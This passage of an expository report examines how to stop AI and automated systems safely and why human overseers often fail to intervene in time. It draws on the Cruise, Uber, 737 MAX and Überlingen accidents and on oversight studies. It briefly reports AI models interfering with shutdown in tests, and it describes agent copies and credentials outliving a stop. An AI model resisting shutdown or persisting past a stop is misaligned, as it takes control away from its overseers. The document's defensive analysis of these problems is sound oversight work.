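| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a second stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a more severe collision and to move to the outermost lane after a less severe one. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and chose to move to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not recognise them.

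The taxi therefore injured her further while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concludes that a car should not move after a collision until its system knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone beneath it. He recommends a brief wait for remote staff. In this crash they were connected within five seconds, and some had seen the woman on the bonnet, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Under the machinery standard, a machine in an emergency stop stays still until a person resets it, but the taxi released itself after a twentieth of a second.

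Moving the car is hardest to justify just after a collision, when its information about its surroundings is least reliable and waiting would probably block a lane for only a few minutes. Cruise did have a reason to make its cars move, because stalled ones had already blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the design. When the fire crew arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car exactly where it was.

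Cruise also had a five-step scale for faults in its own cars. At the mildest step a car could finish its shift, and at the most severe it stopped in its lane. The scale is a sensible model for AI systems that can lose some abilities and keep others. But it measured only the condition of the car's equipment, so it didn't account for a person underneath a car that was working properly. The taxi finally stopped because the woman's body had caused its wheels to slip. Without that wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

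The rest of Cruise's fleet stayed on the road after the one car stopped. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive justified this by calling the accident an extremely rare event. That was a poor reason to carry on, because the car had pulled over because of its ordinary software, not a defect in that one vehicle. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in early November.

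### What a halt leaves behind

Most AI systems have no moving parts, so a safe stop depends on what happens to the work they were doing.

| What the halt leaves | Example | What a safe stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless pause | Ranking CVs for a post that closes next month | Stored applications and a date by which someone will read them |
| A gap in a service | Ranking emergency calls | Staff or a simpler system ready within minutes |
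| A process without its controller | Balancing a power grid | Something in control at every moment |
| Decisions in force | Rejected applicants | A list of the decisions and a way to reopen them |

A system can belong in several rows and move between them. A week's pause in ranking CVs is harmless unless the post has to be filled by Monday. A deployer therefore needs to know how to begin each pause and how long it can last.

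An immediate halt can be the wrong kind of stop on a power grid, because supply has to match demand from second to second. Suppose an AI system controls a group of large batteries that is feeding 200 megawatts into the grid. If a stop cuts that output at once, the grid loses as much power as if a fair-sized power station had failed. Other plants can make up the difference only if they have enough in reserve. A better stop takes control away from the AI immediately and lets a simple program reduce the output over several minutes while other plants take over. This resembles a category 1 stop, except that the program must not depend on the system that has gone wrong. Montana's deleted shutdown clause would have required deployers to consider this kind of disruption beforehand.

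The designer also has to decide what the equipment does with the AI's last instruction. It can hold that setting, return to a preset one or hand over to a simpler controller. Holding is safest for the batteries, at least for a few minutes, because the last setting was probably close to what the grid needed. It would be the worst choice for a chlorine controller that is overdosing, because the overdose would continue. A preset dose is better there, though it will be wrong if the flow of water changes much overnight. A simpler controller that adjusts the dose in proportion to the flow would avoid that problem, provided its flow meter works.

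Decisions already in force need different treatment. Suppose a hiring tool has rejected 320 people and the employer's e-mail system has sent 240 of the letters. Even if the tool is stopped, the other 80 letters will go out unless someone also holds the outgoing mail. The employer can then withdraw those 80 decisions quietly, but it has to write to the 240 people who received letters, some of whom may have accepted other jobs. Acting within the first few minutes matters here too, even though nobody is in physical danger.

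### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, so its effects extend well beyond the program that a stop button closes. Suppose an employer gives an agent access to its applicant database, e-mail and calendar, and tells it to reject the weakest candidates and book interviews with the rest. A recruiter notices that it is rejecting qualified people and closes the program. A copy that the agent started for another vacancy may still be running on a different machine, and a scheduled task may launch the agent again the next morning. Some candidates may be marked as rejected in the database although the agent never wrote to them, and others may have received a rejection that the database does not show.

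An agent may also keep its access to other systems after its account is disabled, because disabling the account does not always cancel digital keys it has already issued. If a key remains valid for an hour and a forgotten copy of the agent uses it to send ten e-mails a minute, 600 more people could receive e-mails after the employer believes the agent has stopped.

A workable order is:

1. **Block outgoing actions.** If all the agent's requests pass through one gateway, a single switch there halts every copy that uses it. Otherwise, staff have to pause the mail server and the other systems one by one.
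2. **Revoke credentials,** starting with any that allow the agent to create new ones. This also cuts off copies that nobody has found yet.
3. **Disable schedules and automatic restarts, then shut down the agent and its copies.** If staff reverse these two steps, software that restarts crashed programs may bring the agent back.
4. **Save the logs and unfinished work** before anyone starts to tidy up. Without them, the employer cannot tell which actions it has to undo.
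5. **Reverse or complete what the agent left half done.** Payments that clear tonight come before database entries that will look the same tomorrow.

In the fifth step, it usually makes sense to undo the latest action first, since later actions often depend on earlier ones. But reversing an action can be unfair. If the agent wrongly rejected one candidate and gave her interview slot to another, taking the slot back would harm the second candidate, who did nothing wrong. The employer should find the first candidate a new slot instead. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be undone, so the best available remedy is to send a correction promptly.

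Sometimes the first step is dangerous. An agent stopped halfway through reconfiguring a set of pumps might leave one valve open and another shut. For tasks like this, the deployer needs a short shutdown sequence that separate software can run once the agent no longer has control. Pausing the agent with its access intact corresponds to a category 2 stop, which is convenient for routine maintenance but unsuitable when the agent may be dangerous.

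Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. The gateway and the list of credentials should therefore belong to an account that the agent cannot use or change.

How safely an agent can be stopped depends largely on how the deployer set it up. Machinery engineers define in advance which part of a factory each stop button controls, which ISO calls the button's span of control. If an agent shares its credentials with the payroll system, revoking them on the last day of the month could leave the whole staff unpaid, so a manager might hesitate for an hour. If the agent has its own credentials, and a register records every copy and scheduled task it creates, the manager can cut it off without putting payroll at risk.

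### The fallback and the loss of skill

A fallback needs enough people as well as a procedure. Suppose an ambulance service receives 60 calls an hour and a dispatcher can rank 12 an hour by hand. The service needs five dispatchers to work without its AI. With three, the queue grows by 24 calls an hour, so a fallback that is adequate for twenty minutes becomes dangerous by the end of the evening.

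AI can also increase the workload beyond what people could handle without it. An employer with a fast ranking tool may advertise more widely and receive 4,000 applications where it used to receive 400. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one recruiter almost 17 weeks. The employer's recruiters still know how to read a CV, but they could not take over this much work if the tool stopped. The employer could close applications early or read a random sample, and it would do well to decide which before it has to stop the tool.

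Operators lose skill because a reliable system gives them little practice. If a water plant has eight technicians and its controller stops four times a year, each technician doses by hand about once every two years. Those are also the hardest occasions, because the controller handles the ordinary ones. New staff may never have dosed by hand, the colleagues who could teach them retire, and none of this is visible while the controller works.

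Written instructions are a weak substitute for practice. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee told the investigators that staff had abandoned it on the night of the collision because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman concludes that companies must regularly rehearse their crisis procedures. The playbook covered the company's response rather than the driving, but a manual water-dosing procedure could fail in the same way if the night shift first reads it during an emergency.

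The plant could switch the controller off for one planned shift a month, with a supervisor present. Together with the four real stops, this would give each technician about two turns a year instead of one every two years. The plant can check whether two are enough by timing how long each technician takes to reach the correct dose and hold it. These shifts carry some risk, because manual dosing is probably less accurate than a controller that is working well. If a plant finds this risk too great even on a quiet, supervised shift, it does not have a usable fallback.

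An automatic fallback does not rely on anyone's memory, and for fast processes it may be the only option. A simple timer or a controller with fixed rules can take over within a second. The backup must not depend on the same faulty sensor as the AI. Someone also has to test it, because a backup that has been idle for three years may have failed unnoticed.

Switching back from the fallback also needs care. Some controllers add up past errors to decide how strongly to correct the next dose. If a controller keeps adding while a technician doses by hand, it may make a huge correction as soon as someone reconnects it. The technician should clear that total and compare the controller's proposed dose with a hand test before returning control of the pump to it. A hiring agent's waiting tasks need a similar check, because when it restarts it may send the rejections that the employer stopped it to prevent.

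## Whether a person can intervene in time

A stop button protects people only if somebody presses it soon enough. The oversight duties in the AI Act and similar laws therefore depend on an argument with five premises:

1. The danger is visible to the overseer.
2. The overseer notices it.
3. The overseer understands what it means.
4. The overseer decides to intervene.
5. The intervention takes effect before the harm occurs.

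The overseer fails if any one of these five conditions is false, so an overseer who is fairly reliable on each can still be a poor safeguard. If each condition holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones hold, the overseer prevents the harm only 59 per cent of the time.

### Errors that look like good work

A technician can see a chlorine dose climbing on a screen, but many AI errors look just like correct results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such errors by asking 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Participants could read, change and run the code, and question the agent. They submitted the code once it had passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it.

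The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the rest, it contained an error that the checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39 per cent). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on a similar warning, since overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias. The experiment suggests that people will not find many hidden errors through awareness alone.

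Knowledge of the work seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A deployer choosing people to oversee a hiring tool should therefore probably favour skilled recruiters over people with experience of using AI.

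Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the hidden error (10.8 minutes) than on tasks in which they did not (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures do not prove that slower checking finds more errors. But an employer that allows overseers five minutes per task should not expect them to fix errors as often as participants who took eleven.

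These results may not carry over to ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. People may take more care when a mistake could hurt someone. But two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained an error, and overseers of a working system would see far fewer.

### Noticing a rare fault

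If a water plant's AI controller sets a dose every five minutes and gets four a year wrong, the technicians overseeing it see about 26,000 normal doses for every faulty one. Halving the fault rate raises that to about 53,000, which makes the controller safer but gives the technicians even less reason to expect a fault.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared to intervene when intervention is most needed.

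An operator may fail to intervene in time partly because they aren't paying enough attention. Psychologists use "automation complacency" for a person's failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because it seldom fails. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews the research, including work by Parasuraman and Manzey. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

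Technicians who look away are responding naturally to a task in which looking almost never matters. This complacency is not laziness, and telling them to concentrate harder does little to change it.

Complacency makes a person slow to notice a problem. Watching a process instead of running it also makes them slow to understand the problem, because they lose track of what is happening. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley and Kiris studied in the 1990s. A technician who has only been watching the controller may see the alarm at once but need ten minutes to work out that the water turned cloudy at midnight and that one sensor has been reading low ever since. A technician who had been dosing by hand would already know this.

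A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, a single alarm early in the shift will not keep a technician alert for the rest of it.

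### Understanding and deciding

An overseer intervenes in time if the following steps take less time than the danger takes to cause harm:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the system's own stopping time < time from the first visible sign to the harm*

Suppose over-chlorinated water takes 40 minutes to reach the first tap. The technician checks the dose every 15 minutes, needs five minutes for a hand test and one to decide, and can then halt the dosing within a minute. The table gives the longest time each arrangement would take to halt the dosing.

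| Minutes needed | One plant | One plant, with a manager's approval | Six plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Understanding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Acting and stopping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** | **42** | **67** |

The same person with the same button succeeds in the first arrangement but can fail in the other two. If an alarm cut the time for noticing to one minute, the total would be 28 minutes even with the manager's approval, and eight minutes at six plants, provided the alarms did not all sound at once.

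The technician can also stop the controller first and do the hand test afterwards. This makes sense when stopping does little harm. Knight Capital's staff lost much of their 45 minutes looking for the cause while their system kept trading. An ambulance service with too few dispatchers has less freedom to stop first.

Overseers take particularly long to understand what an AI agent is doing. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent produces a long stream of plans, tool choices and messages, and even a simple question, such as why it changed course, may be impossible to answer in practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats finding and defining an agent's errors as a research problem in its own right. An overseer who knows that something is wrong but not where may be able to stop the agent but can hardly correct it.

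### Takeover times in automated driving

The best measurements of how fast people intervene come from cars that drive themselves until a person has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sat in a simulated self-driving car until a warning sounded or an obstacle appeared, and the researchers measured how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button.

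The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h a car travels almost 28 metres every second, so it covers these distances before the driver does anything:

| Takeover | Seconds | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest average in any condition | 0.69 | 19 m |
| Mean for urgent situations | 2.25 | 63 m |
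| Mean for all conditions | 2.72 | 76 m |
| Mean for situations with little urgency | 3.95 | 110 m |
| Slowest average in any condition | 19.79 | 550 m |

The car needs another 43 metres to stop if the driver brakes hard on a dry road, decelerating at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. A driver with the mean takeover time would therefore stop after about 118 metres.

Some of the variation reflects choice more than ability. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which participants had no need to hurry. Other differences matter more for safety. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, but in real driving they may get only one attempt.

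An average response time is also a poor guide to crash risk, which depends on the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues warned that their figures cannot show how much time is safe, partly because studies left out people who never responded. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where nobody could get hurt. They also measured how quickly drivers responded but not how well, and some drivers who reacted quickly braked or steered dangerously.

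*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study based on real driving, draws attention to slow takeovers, citing Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 finding that drivers in no immediate danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled more than 700 metres before taking over. A designer who allowed three seconds because the average is 2.7 would leave many drivers too little time. Aircraft designers face the same problem when they assume a reaction time for pilots.

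### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
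| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay before any emergency response |
| 1 | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
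| 0.02 | The driver turned the wheel |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it changed her classification, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although the company's training prepared safety drivers for them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not warn the driver during that second. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact, which left the most urgent cases to the driver.

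The driver could not have responded to the alarm, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest average response in the takeover studies is more than three times as long. An alarm at the start of the delay would have given her 1.2 seconds, about a second less than the mean for urgent takeovers. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had responded normally to an alarm signaling that the system was switching off, taking control three seconds later.

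The NTSB estimated that if the driver had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The mean takeover time falls within that range, so she would have had little time to spare.

The car's original automatic brakes would probably have done better than either. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision without the driver's help, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The actual impact was at 63 km/h. Uber had disabled Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the car could not prioritize between the two systems' braking commands.

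The driver had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

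The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak supervision as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person's main job had been to record events, but the NTSB thought that person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties.

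Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). Whether overseers should be blamed for such failures is a separate question from whether they can prevent them. On prevention, the NTSB's evidence is fairly clear that an attentive person might have saved Herzberg, but that Uber had given one person a task that people do badly and had removed safeguards that could have compensated for human error.

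### How oversight rules can excuse flawed systems

If overseers often fail, a rule that requires one may be harmful as well as ineffective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. It also argued that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because a public body can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

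Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly flags one in ten honest claimants for fraud. Adding a reviewer lets the office avoid having to improve or abandon the software, because it can say that a person makes the final decision, even if that person overturns few of the wrong flags. Reviewers may have little opportunity to do more. Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, has observed that they often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the university news item *Green* (Hindi, 2025).

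This criticism applies more to Korea's exemption for human review than to the EU's approach, because the EU's rules on accuracy and risk management apply whether or not the overseer is effective.

The argument is much stronger against using oversight to justify permitting a system than against adding it as an extra protection. A reviewer who catches 39 per cent of hidden errors is worth having if the deployer tests the system as thoroughly as it would without one. But suppose the deployer tests less because a reviewer is there, and twice as many errors get through testing. For every 100 errors that would have reached the public with full testing and no reviewer, the reviewer now faces 200 and misses 122.

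Green's remedy is to move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using it and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. This would be slow for minor tools, and evidence about a new system is hard to obtain before anyone has used it. The demand is reasonable for high-risk systems, because the deployer can run a trial with known faults before relying on an overseer.

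### Ways to improve the odds

Better warnings help people notice that they need to intervene. In the takeover studies, drivers who heard or felt a warning responded 1.41 seconds faster on average than drivers who only saw one, though this result comes from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues expected more benefit from training drivers and from sensors that detect trouble earlier. A system can give a warning only after it has recognised a danger, and Uber's software did so only 1.2 seconds before impact.

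For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, meaning points where the interface makes the overseer stop and think. Before deleting a database, an agent could require the overseer to type the database's name and the date of its last backup. Requiring this before every minor step would probably produce what they call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Friction is therefore best kept for irreversible actions.

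A deployer can also reduce the amount of material people have to check by choosing a system that needs less human review, which a comparison of accuracy alone can miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two agent systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of its work to reach 76 per cent reliability, while the other needed 29.6 per cent reviewed to reach the same level. Over 1,000 tasks, the second system would need 96 fewer reviews, saving 16 hours if each review takes ten minutes.

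Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to rotate overseers before their attention fades. After the crash, Uber limited its drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, brought back the second crew member and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Rotation relieves tiredness, but it does not make faults more common. If the water plant doubles its pool from eight technicians to 16, each will see a real fault about once every four years instead of every two.

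Planted faults let people practise catching errors, which they rarely get to do with a reliable system. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Their confidence barely changed, and greater familiarity with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that people miss fewer rare cancer cells when their feedback includes many such cells.

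If the plant simulated one fault in every eight-hour shift, its technicians would see 1,095 simulated faults a year and four real ones, and they might reasonably assume that any strange reading was a drill. The plant therefore has to require the same response to real and simulated faults, and make sure that a simulated fault never changes the real dose.

The most reliable improvement for fast systems is to let a machine stop first and have a person review the stop afterwards. The reviewer must still understand what happened, but may have an hour to do so instead of a second. This causes more false stops, which Uber had tried to avoid. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and let the software brake even when it could only soften an impact. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's brakes could stay enabled, which evidently solved the technical conflict that had led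 Uber to disable them.

An automatic safeguard reacts only to dangers that somebody has specified. For example, a limit on the chlorine dose would not detect that a water treatment plant was treating the wrong tank. People are slower and less consistent, but they can recognise a danger that no designer listed. A reviewer can also undo the benefit of an automatic stop by restarting the system too readily, especially if the last ten stops were false alarms.

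### Which systems a person can stop

To decide whether an overseer is enough, a deployer should compare the time available with a slow overseer's response time on a bad night, not with the average response time.

| System | Time from visible sign to serious harm | What can stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Car approaching a pedestrian | A few seconds | Automatic brakes; a person only if already watching the road |
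| Faulty trading system | Seconds | An automatic limit; a person can only reduce the loss |
| AI agent deleting files | Less than a second for each action | Restricted permissions, or approval before the action |
| Chlorine controller | Tens of minutes | A technician with an alarm and authority to act |
| Biased hiring tool | Weeks or months | A person who compares past results |

An AI agent can move between these categories depending on what it is doing. A person can follow an agent that drafts one report an hour. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and each takes 30 seconds to check, a person can check only a fifth of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit restricts how much an agent can do between checks, though it does not make the overseer any faster.

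Even a slow process may need an automatic limit for sudden, severe failures. A technician has time to correct a dose that drifts upwards over half an hour, but may not have time to stop a pump that suddenly opens fully while they are at another site. A maximum dose built into the pump guards against the sudden failure, so the technician only has to correct gradual drift.

An employer using a hiring tool has weeks to act, but the first premise fails unless somebody compiles the results that reveal the bias.

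## Aviation: the pilot's final authority and its limits

Airline pilots spend much of each flight supervising automation, and the law gives them unusually wide power over it. The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The pilot needs no prior permission, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask for a written report afterwards.

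The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, has an equivalent rule, which the EU has adopted almost word for word. ICAO's version lets pilots depart from the rules only when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", a slightly different trigger that does not mention immediate action.

Final authority over a flight belongs to one person, the pilot in command. AOPA, a US pilots' association, quotes the legal definition, which requires that person to be designated before or during the flight and to hold the appropriate qualifications. The AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but the deployer has to give it to them. A water utility could tell its technicians to phone a manager before every stop, whereas an airline cannot reserve the captain's final decision for an office on the ground.

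### Disengaging the autopilot

Legal authority is of little use to a pilot who cannot take control quickly. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the US design standard for airliners, requires quick disengagement controls for the autopilot on both pilots' control wheels and for autothrust, which sets engine power, on the thrust levers. Pilots can therefore switch off the automation without taking their hands off the controls they are about to use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching standard.

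The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require this kind of assessment, although a careful provider would assess what would happen if its stop button failed.

Pilots do not always use the button to disconnect the autopilot before they take the controls. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes cases in which the pilot and the autopilot worked against each other as a result. One aircraft pitched so sharply that people on board felt 2.3 times normal gravity, and four were injured. Airline crews learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but pilots tried to overpower the autopilot in every case that the NTSB and human-factors researchers studied.

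The NTSB responded by asking for a design standard, because training had evidently not been enough. The US helicopter rule in eCFR, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that a single pilot be able to overpower the autopilot as well as disengage it. The same instinct could cause trouble at a water plant, where a technician in a hurry might close a valve by hand and a controller that detected the falling flow might drive the pump harder. The controller should instead release the pump as soon as someone operates the equipment manually.

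### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after pilots failed to overcome an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing and the FAA had expected pilots to respond.

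The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. If that angle gets too high, the wings stall. MCAS countered the engines' effect by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. It relied on one of two angle-of-attack sensors, and on both flights that sensor's reading was far too high.

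MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, so the autopilot's disengagement button was no remedy. The pilots had three other ways to resist it:

| Control | Effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose against the stabiliser | The pilot had to keep pulling |
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped or reversed the stabiliser's movement | MCAS moved it again after five seconds if the sensor still read too high |
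| Cutout switches | Disconnected MCAS from the stabiliser's motor | They also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving a wheel to turn by hand |

The trim switches were an override that lapsed after five seconds, and the cutout switches were a stop. The Lion Air crew used the trim switches. They also kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes by extending the flaps, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly.

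A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's account does not mention the captain reporting the repeated nose-down movement or the switches that had ended it.

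The Ethiopian crew also used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down. The switches disconnected the electric trim, which was the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about 32 seconds before impact, when the crew made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have let the pilots keep using the electric trim.

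### What the certification assumed

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification depended on four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with ordinary control movements.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
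- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that caused the movement, so the test pilots did not experience the other effects of that fault. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews had to work out which of several emergency procedures to use while keeping the aircraft in the air.

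The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB described a gap between Boeing's assumptions and what the pilots experienced. It left the analysis of the pilots' performance to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, so its findings do not settle how much better the crews could have done. The findings do show that Boeing had not tested the safeguard its hazard rating depended on.

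A deployer can make the same mistake when testing its overseers. If the water utility types an excessive dose into the controller and times the technician's response, it tests only whether the technician notices a high number. Simulating a drifting sensor would be a better test, because the technician would also face the fault's misleading readings and secondary alarms.

In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB called for manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners to consider every alert that might accompany a fault, for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show which action is most urgent. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

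Boeing's redesign reduced the need for a fast override. Shepardson (2019) reported that MCAS would no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it would act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the first change alone would probably have kept MCAS inactive on both.

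The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, with new software and simulator training for its pilots. The next month, Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise their responses. Congress later exempted designs already awaiting approval, including two versions of the MAX, provided Boeing added other safety features.

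### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew followed an automatic warning and the other obeyed an air traffic controller. All 71 people on board died. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the accident from the German investigation.

Both aircraft carried a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. At high altitude, it gives a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that point and a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

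A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and a DHL cargo Boeing were both flying at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole area from two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call but could not get through.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
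|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews received a traffic warning |
| 43 | The controller instructed the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS sounded "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS directed the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported its descent while the controller was busy at the other screen |
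| 8 | TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The controller had also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, but it was approaching from the left.

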